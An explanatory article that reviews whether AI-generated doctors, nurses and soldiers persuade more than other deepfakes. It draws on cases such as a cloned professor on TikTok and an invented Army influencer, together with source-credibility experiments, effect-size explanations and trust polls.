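# Do AI-generated doctors, nurses and veterans persuade more than other deepfakes?

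## What a synthetic professional is and what the comparison asks

Generative AI can produce a speaker who looks and sounds like a doctor, nurse or soldier, either by copying a real one or by inventing one. People use these speakers to sell supplements, attract followers and spread political messages, and medical researchers have also openly tried using them to teach patients. Because many people trust these occupations, a fake doctor might well persuade better than other fakes. But it is hard to tell from the fakes that circulate online whether the occupation itself makes them more persuasive.

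In August 2025 a colleague asked David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor and professor at the University of Liverpool, whether he knew he was on TikTok. Somebody had altered footage of a talk he gave at a Public Health England conference so that he appeared to describe a menopause symptom and recommend a probiotic. The clip drew more than 365,000 views before TikTok banned the account, according to Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025).

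Jessica Foster is an AI-generated US Army soldier whose Instagram account gained more than a million followers in four months. The account showed a blonde woman posing with a fighter jet and walking a tarmac with President Trump. The Army could find no record of her, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026).

### Cloned and invented professionals

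Foster and the TikTok version of Taylor-Robinson are both *synthetic personas*, meaning speakers or account holders who are presented as real people but whose face, voice, text or life story comes from AI. They are also *professional personas*, because they claim or display a trusted occupation. Taylor-Robinson's double is a *cloned professional*, which copies the face or voice of a real, identifiable professional. Foster is an *invented professional*, who corresponds to no real person. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for medicine in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. They argue that impersonating a real clinician appropriates existing authority, while inventing one requires constructing the appearance of expertise from nothing.

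The maker of a clone borrows one person's reputation. A suspicious viewer who looks up Taylor-Robinson will find a real professor. The reputation need not fit the message (he is not a menopause expert), and the person cloned can object, as he did. The maker of an invented professional borrows only what people think of the occupation. Military.com's *AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel 'Digital Stolen Valor' Rise* takes its name for the practice, "digital stolen valor", from a watchdog group that tracks false claims of military service.

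An invented professional's name is also easy to replace. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that by November 2026 the Foster account had gone from Instagram, but an account on X was posting what appeared to be some of the same pictures, still showing the uniform, under the name "Anna Blackwell". The X account had changed its username seven times.

The difference between a cloned professional and an invented one is less clear to the audience than to the person cloned. Most people who saw the menopause clip had probably never heard of Taylor-Robinson. They saw a professor speaking at a conference, and an invented professor might have persuaded them just as well. A clone should have an advantage mainly among people who recognise the face or check the name.

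The distinction between real and invented doctors matters even more for anyone writing rules. The American Medical Association wants a ban on AI-generated content that uses a physician's identity without consent to convey a false endorsement and is likely to mislead patients. That wording covers Taylor-Robinson's situation but fits an invented doctor poorly, because no physician's identity has been misused.

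### What "deepfake" covers

Writers disagree about whether an invented person is a deepfake. *Doctors’ perceptions of using their digital twins in patient care* (2023) uses the word only for AI-generated characters that depict real humans. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* (2025) also applies it to entirely synthetic people. Foster is a deepfake only under the second definition.

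European regulators have chosen the wide sense of "deepfake". The EU's AI Act requires those who deploy AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they have done so, and the European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2026) explain what the word means. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft guidelines cover a realistic depiction of a fictitious but natural-looking person, even if nobody intended fraud. Another firm, Reed Smith, notes that the final guidelines kept this broad reading, although in everyday speech the word suggests impersonation or malice. The wide sense is more useful for comparing personas because the narrow one would exclude every invented doctor, nurse and soldier.

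### Which deepfake to compare with

To judge whether a fake doctor persuades more than "other deepfakes", we need to specify which ones. A *generic deepfake* is synthetic audio or video whose speaker doesn't claim a trusted occupation, but this category is still varied. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. Several of the experiments used a fake politician, while others used altered film scenes or people whom the experimenters described as dead. Many didn't compare deepfakes with any other medium, such as the same falsehood in text.

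The fair baseline for an AI-generated doctor is an unknown speaker with no stated occupation. Researchers can then keep the face, voice, script and setting the same and change only the sign of the profession, such as a line of introduction or a white coat, so that any difference in persuasion comes from the profession. Politicians are a poor baseline because viewers have party loyalties and remember what the politician has said before, so a fake doctor may outperform a fake politician only because the politician is unpopular. Celebrities are a poor baseline because their fame and popularity can make the profession's effect look smaller than it is.

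Experiments that look relevant often fail this test. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler's *Beyond Credibility* compared a deepfake, a crudely edited video and a real video in a false context among 802 people. All three showed the same politician with the same false message. This is a sensible way to study editing techniques, but it can't isolate the effect of occupation because the speaker never changes.

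Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) came closer to this comparison in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In their second experiment, a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A voiceover introduced her either as a doctor and "respected local GP" or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. People who heard the first introduction believed the accusation more. But nobody saw her without one of these introductions, so the first may have increased belief, the second may have reduced it, or both. The first also presented her as a respected, long-standing member of the community, which could have made her more believable whatever her profession.

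Testing clones of real people takes one more comparison, because viewers who recognize the face may be swayed by the person's reputation as well as the occupation. A researcher could give the same script to a cloned doctor, an invented doctor and an unknown speaker. The difference in persuasion between the first two would measure the effect of personal reputation, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of the occupation.

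### Three questions

The claim that synthetic professionals are especially persuasive involves three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

*Does the profession increase persuasion when the message is the same?* Holding the message constant is the most basic requirement, because real doctors often say different things from other people, and say them better. If a doctor's video changes more minds because it contains a better argument, the difference isn't due to the title.

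*Does the profession raise persuasion more, less or equally when the speaker is synthetic?* Suppose, with invented figures, that people rate their agreement with a health claim from 0 to 100. They average 50 after hearing a real stranger and 58 after hearing a real doctor, so the profession adds eight points. Now suppose they average 46 after hearing a synthetic stranger. If they average 54 after hearing a synthetic doctor, the profession again adds eight points, and AI hasn't changed its effect. If they average 50, it adds only four, and if they average 60, it adds fourteen. The fake doctor beats the fake stranger in all three cases, but the profession adds more for a synthetic speaker than for a real one only in the last. More than one answer is plausible. Viewers who notice nothing odd have no reason to treat a fake doctor differently from a real one, while viewers who half notice may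 distrust the doctor more than they would have distrusted a stranger.

*Does the increase survive when people learn that the speaker is fake?* It may, even though no doctor has vouched for anything, because people do not always discard what they know to be false. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) told people that a video was a deepfake before showing them a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. These viewers still rated him guiltier than did people who could not hear the confession. Psychologists call this *continued influence*. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that the fictional set-up may have led some participants to treat the confession as part of the story. Every participant also saw an official with the same job, so the study tested the influence of the message but not of the speaker's profession.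 It is still an open question whether a doctor persuades more than a stranger when people know that both are fake.

It also matters exactly what people learn about a video. A hospital might make an AI copy of a consenting doctor to read out advice that the doctor has approved. The label "This video is AI-generated" would be true of both that copy and Taylor-Robinson's double, so it would not tell viewers whether a doctor had approved the words. Baydili and colleagues therefore separate checking whether evidence supports the health claim from checking whether the claim really comes from the person on screen.

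### How experiments measure the difference

Follower counts are not enough to answer these questions. Foster had good looks, partisan politics and apparent closeness to the president as well as a uniform, and there was no otherwise identical persona without the uniform for comparison. The Philadelphia Inquirer also describes AI-generated truckers who drew large audiences with the same politics, which hints that military rank was not essential.

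Experimenters avoid this problem with *random assignment*, in which chance decides which version each participant sees. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, trust in doctors and everything else, so a later difference between them must come from the version or from luck, which experimenters can gauge with statistics. Spearing and colleagues randomly divided 1,250 British participants among five conditions in each of their experiments.

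One of those conditions was a *control group*, which read a written account of the crash but saw no video. Clark and Lewandowsky made a subtler control for their bribery video by covering the incriminating words with the noise of a slot machine. The difference between people who received a message and a comparable control group is the *persuasion effect*. This comparison shows the effect of the message, but researchers also need the unknown speaker to find out the effect of the profession.

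Researchers report such differences in several units. The simplest is a *percentage-point change* on a scale from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 50 and the group that saw the message 56, the effect is six points, even though 56 is 12 percent more than 50. Other scales are easy to convert. Clark and Lewandowsky measured belief in the official's guilt from −3 to +3, and in their first experiment the warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. The gap is 1.27 on a six-unit scale, or about 21 points out of 100.

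The *standardised effect size*, or *d*, is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. It lets readers compare studies that used different scales. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Clark and Lewandowsky's gap gives a *d* of 0.96. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average warned viewer believed in the official's guilt more than roughly 83 percent of the control group did. With a *d* of 0.2, that figure would be about 58 percent.

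*Partial eta squared* (η²ₚ) expresses an effect as a share of variance. It is the variation in people's answers that goes with one factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor in the experiment explains. Spearing and colleagues report 0.103, or about 10 percent, for the contrast between the GP and the socialite. Most of the variation in any opinion comes from differences between people, so a share of 10 percent can be a fairly large effect. For two groups of equal size, d ≈ 2√(η²ₚ / (1 − η²ₚ)), which gives about 0.68 here. Partial eta squared has no sign, so readers need the averages to see which way an effect ran. In the team's first experiment, the witness's accent had a partial eta squared of 0.010, and the effect ran opposite to their prediction.

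These figures are all estimates from samples, and a *confidence interval* shows how precise they are. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. Clark and Lewandowsky give an interval of 0.64 to 1.28 for the d of 0.96, which came from 175 people. Their second experiment made the same comparison with only 82 people and found a d of 0.60, with an interval of 0.14 to 1.05. Both intervals are entirely above zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the second is wide enough to include both a tiny effect and a very large one.

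There may still be an effect when an interval includes zero. Clark and Lewandowsky compared a warning about the specific video with a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and the difference in guilt ratings was a d of 0.06, with an interval from −0.40 to 0.52. The two warnings may work equally well, or one may be moderately better than the other.

To test whether a profession helps synthetic speakers as much as real ones, researchers compare its effect on how persuasive each kind of speaker is. The difference between the two effects is called an *interaction*, and its estimate includes random error from all four groups: real and synthetic speakers, with and without the profession. If the groups are equal in size, researchers need about four times as many participants to estimate the interaction as precisely as the profession's average effect. An experiment large enough to show that fake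 doctors persuade more than fake strangers may therefore be far too small to show that real doctors have the same advantage over real strangers.

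## Theory and laboratory experiments on source credibility

Long before deepfakes existed, psychologists were testing how persuasive the same message was when attributed to different sources. They call a source *credible* when its audience judges it both expert and trustworthy. Their experiments give good reason to expect that a medical title makes a message more persuasive. They also suggest that this advantage fades, and that its size depends heavily on what the audience already thinks.

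### The Yale experiment

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on current questions, such as whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription. They wrote each article in two versions, one for each side, and put either a respected or a distrusted name at the end. For example, an article about whether anyone could yet build a nuclear submarine carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others.

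The students had answered an opinion survey five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated study. They gave their opinions again right after reading and once more four weeks later. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, which left 244 readings of an article, half of them with the article attributed to a respected source.

Immediately after reading, a net 23.0 percent of cases showed opinion moving towards the article when the source was respected, compared with 6.6 percent when it was distrusted. Hovland and Weiss calculated these net figures by subtracting the cases in which a student moved away from the article. The students learned about equally well from both kinds of source, averaging 3.4 and 3.3 out of four on a quiz. The source also affected what they thought of the reasoning. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72 percent thought the facts justified its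 conclusion when it carried a respected name, compared with 51 percent when it carried a distrusted one.

The gap varied between topics. It was 36 points for the submarine article, but the distrusted source did slightly better for an article on the future of cinemas. That source was a film-gossip columnist, who may have seemed to know something about cinemas. With about 30 readings in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

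Hovland and Weiss mention that some of their sources were fictitious but plausible, though they don't say which. This makes the study a distant precedent for research on invented professionals. One of the fictitious sources may be the *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine*, their respected source on antihistamines, because the well-known journal is called the *New England Journal of Medicine*. About 95 percent of the students rated the possibly fictitious journal trustworthy.

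Hovland and Weiss's experiment, like the deepfake experiment with the GP and the socialite, had no neutral source, and they left that gap to future research. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) later statistically pooled 72 data sets in a meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. Where they could make the comparison, messages from a credible source persuaded no more than messages with no stated source. They presume that readers took the unattributed messages to be credible anyway.

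If so, much of the gap in these experiments arises because bad sources reduce persuasion, and a fake doctor would have a smaller advantage over an unknown speaker than Oppenheimer had over *Pravda*. But viewers can judge an unknown speaker's face, voice and manner, so the comparison with an unattributed text is inexact.

### The sleeper effect

Four weeks later, the respected sources were no longer more persuasive. Agreement with them had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12 percent for the respected sources and 14 percent for the distrusted ones. Psychologists call such a delayed rise the *sleeper effect*. Hovland had already observed it during the Second World War, when an army propaganda film seemed to have changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

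Hovland and Weiss concluded that the effect only requires the content to come to mind without its source, even if people still remember who the source was. More than half of the students who had not at first shared a distrusted source's position could still name that source after four weeks, so forgetting the speaker sooner than the words does not fully explain the effect.

Kumkale and Albarracín distinguish two forms of the sleeper effect. In an *absolute* sleeper effect, people who had reason to distrust the source become more persuaded over time, by more than any change among people who never saw the message. In a *relative* one, the difference in persuasion between them and people who trusted the source merely shrinks. On average, the 72 data sets showed only the relative form. Persuasion by credible sources fell by about 0.21 (*d*). Persuasion by distrusted sources rose by 0.08, but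 so did agreement among people who had received no message.

The absolute effect did appear, with an average *d* of 0.25, when people learned the reason for distrust only after the message and were able and motivated to think about the message. They had that ability or motivation because they received the message more than once, knew the subject or had something at stake. The effect was larger when the reason for distrust had at first cancelled most of the message's impact. Order may matter because what people learn first tends to last longer, so the message still influences them after the later reason to reject it has faded.

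Someone who watches a video and then finds out that the doctor was fake receives the information in this order. It is less certain that the other conditions are met. For example, a person who half listened to a weak argument while scrolling has little to remember. Experiments on warnings and continued influence test the question more directly.

For viewers who never find out that the doctor is fake, the same results suggest that the doctor's advantage will shrink over time. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes an exception, in which weak messages from credible sources become more persuasive over time. It proposes that this happens when people attend to the source instead of the arguments. A convincing fake doctor with a weak script roughly fits this case. Neither change matters much to a seller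 whose customers order the same evening, because both take time.

### How large the effect is

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, pooled 53 data sets covering 4,502 people. Immediately after the message, credible sources were more persuasive than non-credible ones by a *d* of 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical method. About two weeks later, the advantage was 0.21 or 0.23.

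Wilson and Sherrell's *Source effects in communication and persuasion research* (1993) reports higher figures. On average, differences between sources accounted for 9 percent of the variance in persuasion, and the contrast between experts and non-experts accounted for 16 percent. In an experiment with two equal groups, those shares would correspond to a *d* of about 0.63 and 0.87. But the 9 percent is too high as a forecast for a new experiment, because the average includes only studies that reported significant findings and leaves out those in which the source made no detectable difference.

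In *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, Pornpitakpan (2004) reviewed five decades of research and also concluded that high-credibility sources generally persuade better than low-credibility ones. But she found that credibility could be a liability under some conditions. She grouped the factors that alter its effect into source, message, channel, receiver and "destination", and found that researchers had concentrated on the message and the receiver.

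Kumkale and colleagues found that the advantage of credible over non-credible sources differed greatly between receivers. They judged from each study's topic whether participants were likely to have an attitude already and how much they probably knew. The table gives the advantage as *d*.

| Audience | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
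| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The source mattered most to people who had no other basis for judging the message, but its influence also faded fastest among them. A doctor should therefore gain more persuasiveness from the title when recommending an unfamiliar probiotic than when speaking about abortion or gun control.

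### Expertise and trustworthiness

Credibility has two parts, and a source can have one without the other. *Perceived expertise* is the audience's belief that a speaker knows the truth about the subject, and *perceived trustworthiness* is the belief that the speaker will say it. *Pravda* might have had excellent information about submarines, but American students in 1951 had reason to doubt that the newspaper would share it. Hovland and Weiss asked only about trustworthiness, and their pairs of sources often differed in expertise too, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

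*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came closer to changing trustworthiness alone. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of it. Some participants first read that the chatbot's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning cut persuasion by 28 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 16 to 40 percent.

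The chatbot had the same instructions and abilities in every group, so its loss of persuasiveness came from what people believed about it. A few may have concluded that biased training also made it less knowledgeable. The warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

Professional personas combine expertise and trustworthiness in different ways. A doctor who advertises a supplement has expertise but also a visible reason to exaggerate. A soldier may seem honest to viewers but know no more than they do about inflation or vitamins.

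### When a title works as a shortcut

*Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) summarises two theories of when people rely on the speaker and when they rely on the arguments, then argues against both.

In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model*, how a message persuades people depends on how willing and able they are to think about it. Personal relevance makes people more willing, and distraction makes them less able. People who are both willing and able take the "central route" by examining the arguments and forming an opinion from them. People who lack either take the "peripheral route" and rely on a simple cue, such as the rule that experts are right. Most situations fall between these extremes, and the more people think, the more the arguments affect their opinion and the less the cue does.

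In the middle range, the source can also affect how closely people listen. In one experiment that Kruglanski and Thompson describe, a socially attractive source led people to process the arguments more carefully, which raised agreement when the arguments were strong and lowered it when they were weak. Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions formed through the central route to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour more reliably.

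Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model* holds that people want to be confident enough in a judgment for the purpose at hand, and make only as much effort as that takes. If little is at stake, a rule of thumb such as "experts can be trusted" is enough. Chaiken (1980) pointed out that such a rule can lead people to accept a conclusion without affecting how well they understand the arguments or whether they accept them. If more is at stake, people also examine the arguments, but they can still use the rule at the same time. High stakes may even increase the rule's influence, because people search harder for any useful clue.

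Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, tested how the two processes combine. Participants read a strong, weak or ambiguous message from a source of high or low credibility, and the researchers made the task seem important to only some of them. When the task seemed unimportant, credibility alone determined people's attitudes. When it seemed important and clear arguments contradicted what the source's credibility would suggest, the arguments alone determined them. When it seemed important and the arguments were ambiguous, people thought about them carefully but still interpreted them more favourably if the source was credible.

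Health claims often come with ambiguous evidence, such as a plausible mechanism, a small study and some happy customers. A viewer with a painful condition may watch a fake doctor's video carefully and still give this evidence too much weight because a doctor seems to be presenting it.

High personal relevance doesn't always weaken the effect of a source's professional title. A meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues found that, among audiences that probably already had an attitude, credibility had an effect of 0.31 when the topic had low relevance and 0.33 when it had high relevance. This comparison is weaker evidence than a single randomised experiment, because the studies also differed in their topics and sources. Only two data sets combined high relevance with no prior attitude, which is the situation of a newly diagnosed patient who hears of an unfamiliar treatment.

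Kruglanski and Thompson reject the division into two routes. They argue that the source and the arguments are equivalent kinds of evidence, and that people draw conclusions from both in the same way. "A doctor recommends it" supports a claim if you believe that doctors are usually right, just as "it worked in a trial" supports it if you believe that trials are usually reliable. A short credential is easier to use than a page of argument, which could explain why distracted people rely on it, but attentive people have no reason to ignore it. On this view, a careful viewer may give a doctor's title considerable weight, and would need to check whether the doctor exists to avoid being misled by a fake.

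### The title as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weight a title deserves. It is easiest to apply with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(speaker asserts it if true) / P(speaker asserts it if false)

The prior odds describe what someone believes before hearing the speaker, and the posterior odds describe what that person should believe afterwards. The ratio on the right measures how much more likely the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

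As an example with invented figures, suppose a viewer gives a health claim a 20 percent chance of being true, which is prior odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If a doctor is four times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, the posterior odds are 1 and the viewer's belief should rise to 50 percent. If a stranger is only 1.5 times as likely, the posterior odds are 0.375 and belief should rise to about 27 percent, which is 23 percentage points lower than for the doctor.

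A simple model shows how expertise and trustworthiness produce these ratios. Let *k* be the probability that the speaker both knows the truth and reports it. Otherwise, the speaker is equally likely to assert or deny the claim, whether or not it is true. The ratio is then (1 + *k*)/(1 − *k*). A doctor with a 75 percent chance of knowing the truth and an 80 percent chance of being honest has a *k* of 0.6 and a ratio of 4. A stranger who is equally honest but has only a 25 percent chance of knowing has a *k* of 0.2 and a ratio of 1.5. Because *k* is the product of the two chances, no amount of expertise can make up for a complete lack of honesty, and no amount of honesty can make up for a complete lack of expertise. If an obvious sales motive lowered the doctor's chance of being honest to about 27 percent, the doctor would deserve no more belief than the stranger.

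A fabricated doctor has no knowledge, so the claim comes from whoever wrote the script. If that person would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and belief should stay at 20 percent. If people who make fake doctors prefer false claims, belief should fall, and a ratio of 0.5 would lower it to 11 percent. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI copy that reads out words a real doctor has approved, because the claim still reflects the doctor's judgment. It also doesn't apply to arguments that viewers can check for themselves, because the strength of those arguments doesn't depend on who presents them.

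People who only suspect a fake should end up in between. Suppose a viewer thinks the doctor is as likely to be fabricated as real, and that a fabricated speaker would always make the claim. The viewer would then have a 90 percent chance of hearing the claim if it is true and a 60 percent chance if it is false. That ratio of 1.5 is the same as for a stranger who is certainly real, so the suspected doctor deserves as much belief as that stranger. The same suspicion about the stranger would lower the ratio to about 1.14 and belief to 22 percent. The advantage of the doctor's title would shrink from 23 percentage points to five.

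The formula also explains why a title can matter less when the arguments are strong, even to someone who takes full account of it. Suppose the arguments alone have a ratio of 20 and are independent of the speaker's word. Belief would rise to 95 percent with the doctor and 88 percent with the stranger, a gap of only seven points. An experimenter who saw the gap shrink might conclude that people had stopped considering the source, even though they had considered it just as much.

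Bayes' rule sets a standard for reasoning and doesn't describe what people do. The sleeper effect violates it if people come to believe a claim more only because they have forgotten who made it.

### What to expect from professional personas

These theories lead to several predictions about synthetic doctors, nurses and soldiers, and they agree on most of them.

*The occupation must match the subject.* A title raises the ratio only if it makes the speaker more likely to know whether the claim is true. A nurse's title should help when she talks about wound care, and a soldier's when he talks about conditions in a barracks, but the soldier's should help little when he recommends a probiotic. Viewers who follow a loose shortcut might not make this distinction. A uniform could also make a soldier seem more honest on any subject, but honesty adds little when the speaker is unlikely to know the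 answer.

*The title should matter most for unfamiliar claims.* Kumkale and colleagues found the largest effects among people who had no existing attitudes and little knowledge. The arithmetic partly supports this. If a viewer already gives a claim a 90 percent chance of being true, the doctor in the example would raise this to 97 percent and the stranger to 93 percent, a gap of four points. Political personas mostly address people who have already made up their minds, so a fake soldier's uniform should change few opinions about a well-known politician.

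*Suspicion should reduce a fake professional's persuasiveness more than a generic deepfake's.* In the example above, the doctor loses 23 points and the stranger about five when there is an even chance of fabrication. The doctor loses more because more of the message's force depends on the speaker's title.

The two dual-process theories and the single-route view disagree about how attention changes the effect of a title. Under Petty and Cacioppo's theory, a title should mainly persuade people who are scrolling or distracted, while those who concentrate should rely largely on the arguments if these are clear. Kruglanski and Thompson's view implies that a title can also persuade people who are concentrating, as long as it seems relevant and genuine. An experiment could test these predictions by varying both the speaker's title and the viewers' attention.

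In *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, Malkoç (2026) argues that people approach political and commercial messages with some scepticism but are often more receptive to apparent medical authority, and that a deepfake of a real clinician can transfer that authority to a false claim. He notes that deference to doctors varies between cultures, and presents his framework as an untested proposal.

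### From the classroom to the feed

Most of this evidence comes from settings unlike social media. Of the 72 data sets Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, 88 percent used university students and 75 percent used written text. In 94 percent, people received the message in a laboratory or classroom, and only 3 percent concerned health or biology. Students have more practice than most people at weighing written arguments, which might make them less dependent on a source's title. But they may also know less about chronic illness than the older patients a supplement seller wants to reach.

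Someone reading a written description sees a line such as "by a physician at a teaching hospital" and has little reason to doubt that the physician exists. Someone watching a video infers the profession from a white coat, a stethoscope and a manner of speaking, and also sees signs of age, sex, class and ethnicity. A synthetic face may also look slightly wrong. An effect found with written descriptions might therefore be larger or smaller on video, and we can't tell which from the older experiments.

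Hovland and Weiss acknowledged that they had a "captive audience". Their students read every article because a lecturer asked them to, whereas people on TikTok can leave after a second. A doctor's title might persuade mainly by keeping them watching, and an experiment that requires everyone to finish the message would not measure that effect. It would also not measure the effect of an algorithm showing someone the same doctor ten times, or of hundreds of comments thanking the doctor for the advice.

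Finally, most of these studies asked for opinions, and people who change their opinion on a questionnaire may not go on to buy a pill, refuse a vaccine or change their vote. Trials in which real doctors and veterans deliver messages to the public come closer to measuring behaviour.

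## Trust in real doctors, nurses and veterans, and its effect on persuasion

Nurses, doctors and veterans get some of the highest trust ratings in polls, although Americans trust doctors much less than they did in 2020. In experiments, messages from real professionals have changed opinions and sometimes behaviour. But most of those experiments compared a professional's message with little or no message, and one of the few that compared experts with laypeople found the laypeople more persuasive.

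### Trust in doctors and nurses

*Occupational trust* is the share of people who say in a survey that they trust members of an occupation. The share depends heavily on the question asked. The US polling company Gallup asks Americans to rate the honesty and ethical standards of people in different occupations. In December 2025, 75 percent rated nurses "high" or "very high", compared with 57 percent for medical doctors and 7 percent for members of Congress, according to Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*.

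Another polling company, Ipsos, asks British adults about a list of occupations and whether they "generally trust them to tell the truth, or not". In November 2025, 92 percent trusted nurses and 85 percent trusted doctors, according to Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025). Gallup lets respondents rate doctors' ethics as average, while Ipsos steers people with lukewarm views towards a yes or a no, so the results don't prove that the British think better of their doctors than Americans do.

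In a separate survey of 31 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that doctors were the most trusted occupation, with 58 percent of respondents calling them trustworthy. Only 23 percent said the same of AI chatbots. Viewers who realise that a doctor is AI-generated may therefore see the speaker as an AI rather than a doctor, and trust it much less.

The British survey also asks about "the ordinary man/woman in the street", the closest these polls come to a baseline of an unknown speaker. Doctors' lead in trust over the ordinary person varies a lot between groups.

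| British adults, November 2025 | Trust doctors | Trust the ordinary person | Doctor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 61% | 24 points |
| Generation Z (born from about 1996) | 85% | 46% | 39 points |
| Baby boomers (born about 1945–65) | 86% | 68% | 18 points |
| Labour supporters | 94% | 59% | 35 points |
| Conservative supporters | 94% | 65% | 29 points |
| Reform UK supporters | 76% | 70% | 6 points |

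Young and old people trust doctors equally, but young people trust strangers much less, so a medical title could make more difference to a young audience. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, trust doctors hardly more than strangers. The survey had only 1,022 respondents, so the figures for single parties are rough. Even so, they show that a fake doctor's advantage depends on how much people trust the alternative as well as how much they trust doctors. On TikTok, the alternative may be a social media influencer, whom 6 percent of British people trust to tell the truth.

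### The fall in trust since 2020

The share of Americans who rate doctors' ethics highly has dropped 20 points since its peak in the first year of the pandemic. For *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024) surveyed 443,455 people in all 50 states over almost four years and found a steeper decline in trust. The share with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024, and trust fell in every demographic group they examined.

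Part of that drop may come from a change in the question's wording. Until August 2022 the team asked whether people trusted physicians and hospitals to handle the coronavirus outbreak, and afterwards whether they trusted them "to do what is right". When 4,001 people answered both versions, their answers correlated strongly (0.76), so people who were more trusting on one tended to be more trusting on the other. But one version could still draw higher ratings overall. The starting point was also unusual because it fell in the first weeks of the pandemic.

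Most people with less trust in doctors still had some. In the spring and summer of 2023, 47 percent of the sample trusted physicians and hospitals "some" and fewer than 3 percent "not at all". The researchers asked some of the people with low trust why they felt that way. Of 200 answers, 35 percent concerned financial motives and 27.5 percent concerned poor care or negligence. In terms of source credibility, more of these people doubted doctors' trustworthiness than their expertise. A fake doctor who claims to reveal what drug companies hide could appeal to that suspicion and still gain credibility from looking like a doctor.

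Most Americans trust their own doctors. In January 2025, 85 percent trusted theirs at least a fair amount to make the right health recommendations, down from 93 percent in June 2023, according to polling by the health research organisation KFF reported in Axios' *Trump's health team has a trust issue* (2025). A later KFF poll put the figure at 86 percent. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* describes a partial recovery. Confidence in people's own doctors rose from 2022 to 2024, but confidence in professional medical organisations stayed below its February 2020 level.

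Confidence in the medical system as a whole is far lower. In June 2026, 28 percent of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in it, a new low according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026). An invented doctor is nobody's own doctor and doesn't obviously represent the system, so the 57 percent rating for doctors in general is probably the best guide to how much trust such a persona can gain from the profession.

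Trust in the medical profession differs more by party than trust in one's own doctor does. In Gallup's December 2025 poll, Democrats rated the ethics of doctors 16 points higher than Republicans did, and the ethics of nurses 17 points higher. In the 2023 sample that Perlis and colleagues describe, 51 percent of Democrats had a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals, compared with 39 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of everyone else.

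The gap between Republicans and Democrats nearly closes when people are asked about their own doctors. Elder and O'Brian (2026), in *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, surveyed 21,751 Americans in 2024 and found that Republicans trusted their primary care doctor about three points less than Democrats did on a scale from 0 to 100, and were about three points less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. But in the January 2025 poll, about as many Republicans trusted Donald Trump (84 percent) and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. (81 percent) on health as trusted their own doctors (84 percent). An unfamiliar doctor who contradicted Kennedy would start with no clear advantage among these voters.

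### Soldiers, officers, veterans and the military

Trust in the military is harder to summarise because pollsters ask about several different groups. The Ipsos lists include serving members of the armed forces. Gallup has asked about "military officers", and in December 2025 it asked about the ethics of veterans for the first time. Gallup and the Reagan Institute, a policy centre, also ask about the military as an institution.

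In the latest Reagan Institute survey, from November 2026, 41 percent of Americans had "a great deal" of confidence in the military, down from 70 percent in 2018 (Seck, 2026, *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*). The figure had been 49 percent a year earlier (Reagan Institute, 2025). The military still ranked first among institutions, but fewer people believed it could stay above partisan politics (Reagan Institute, 2026, *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey*).

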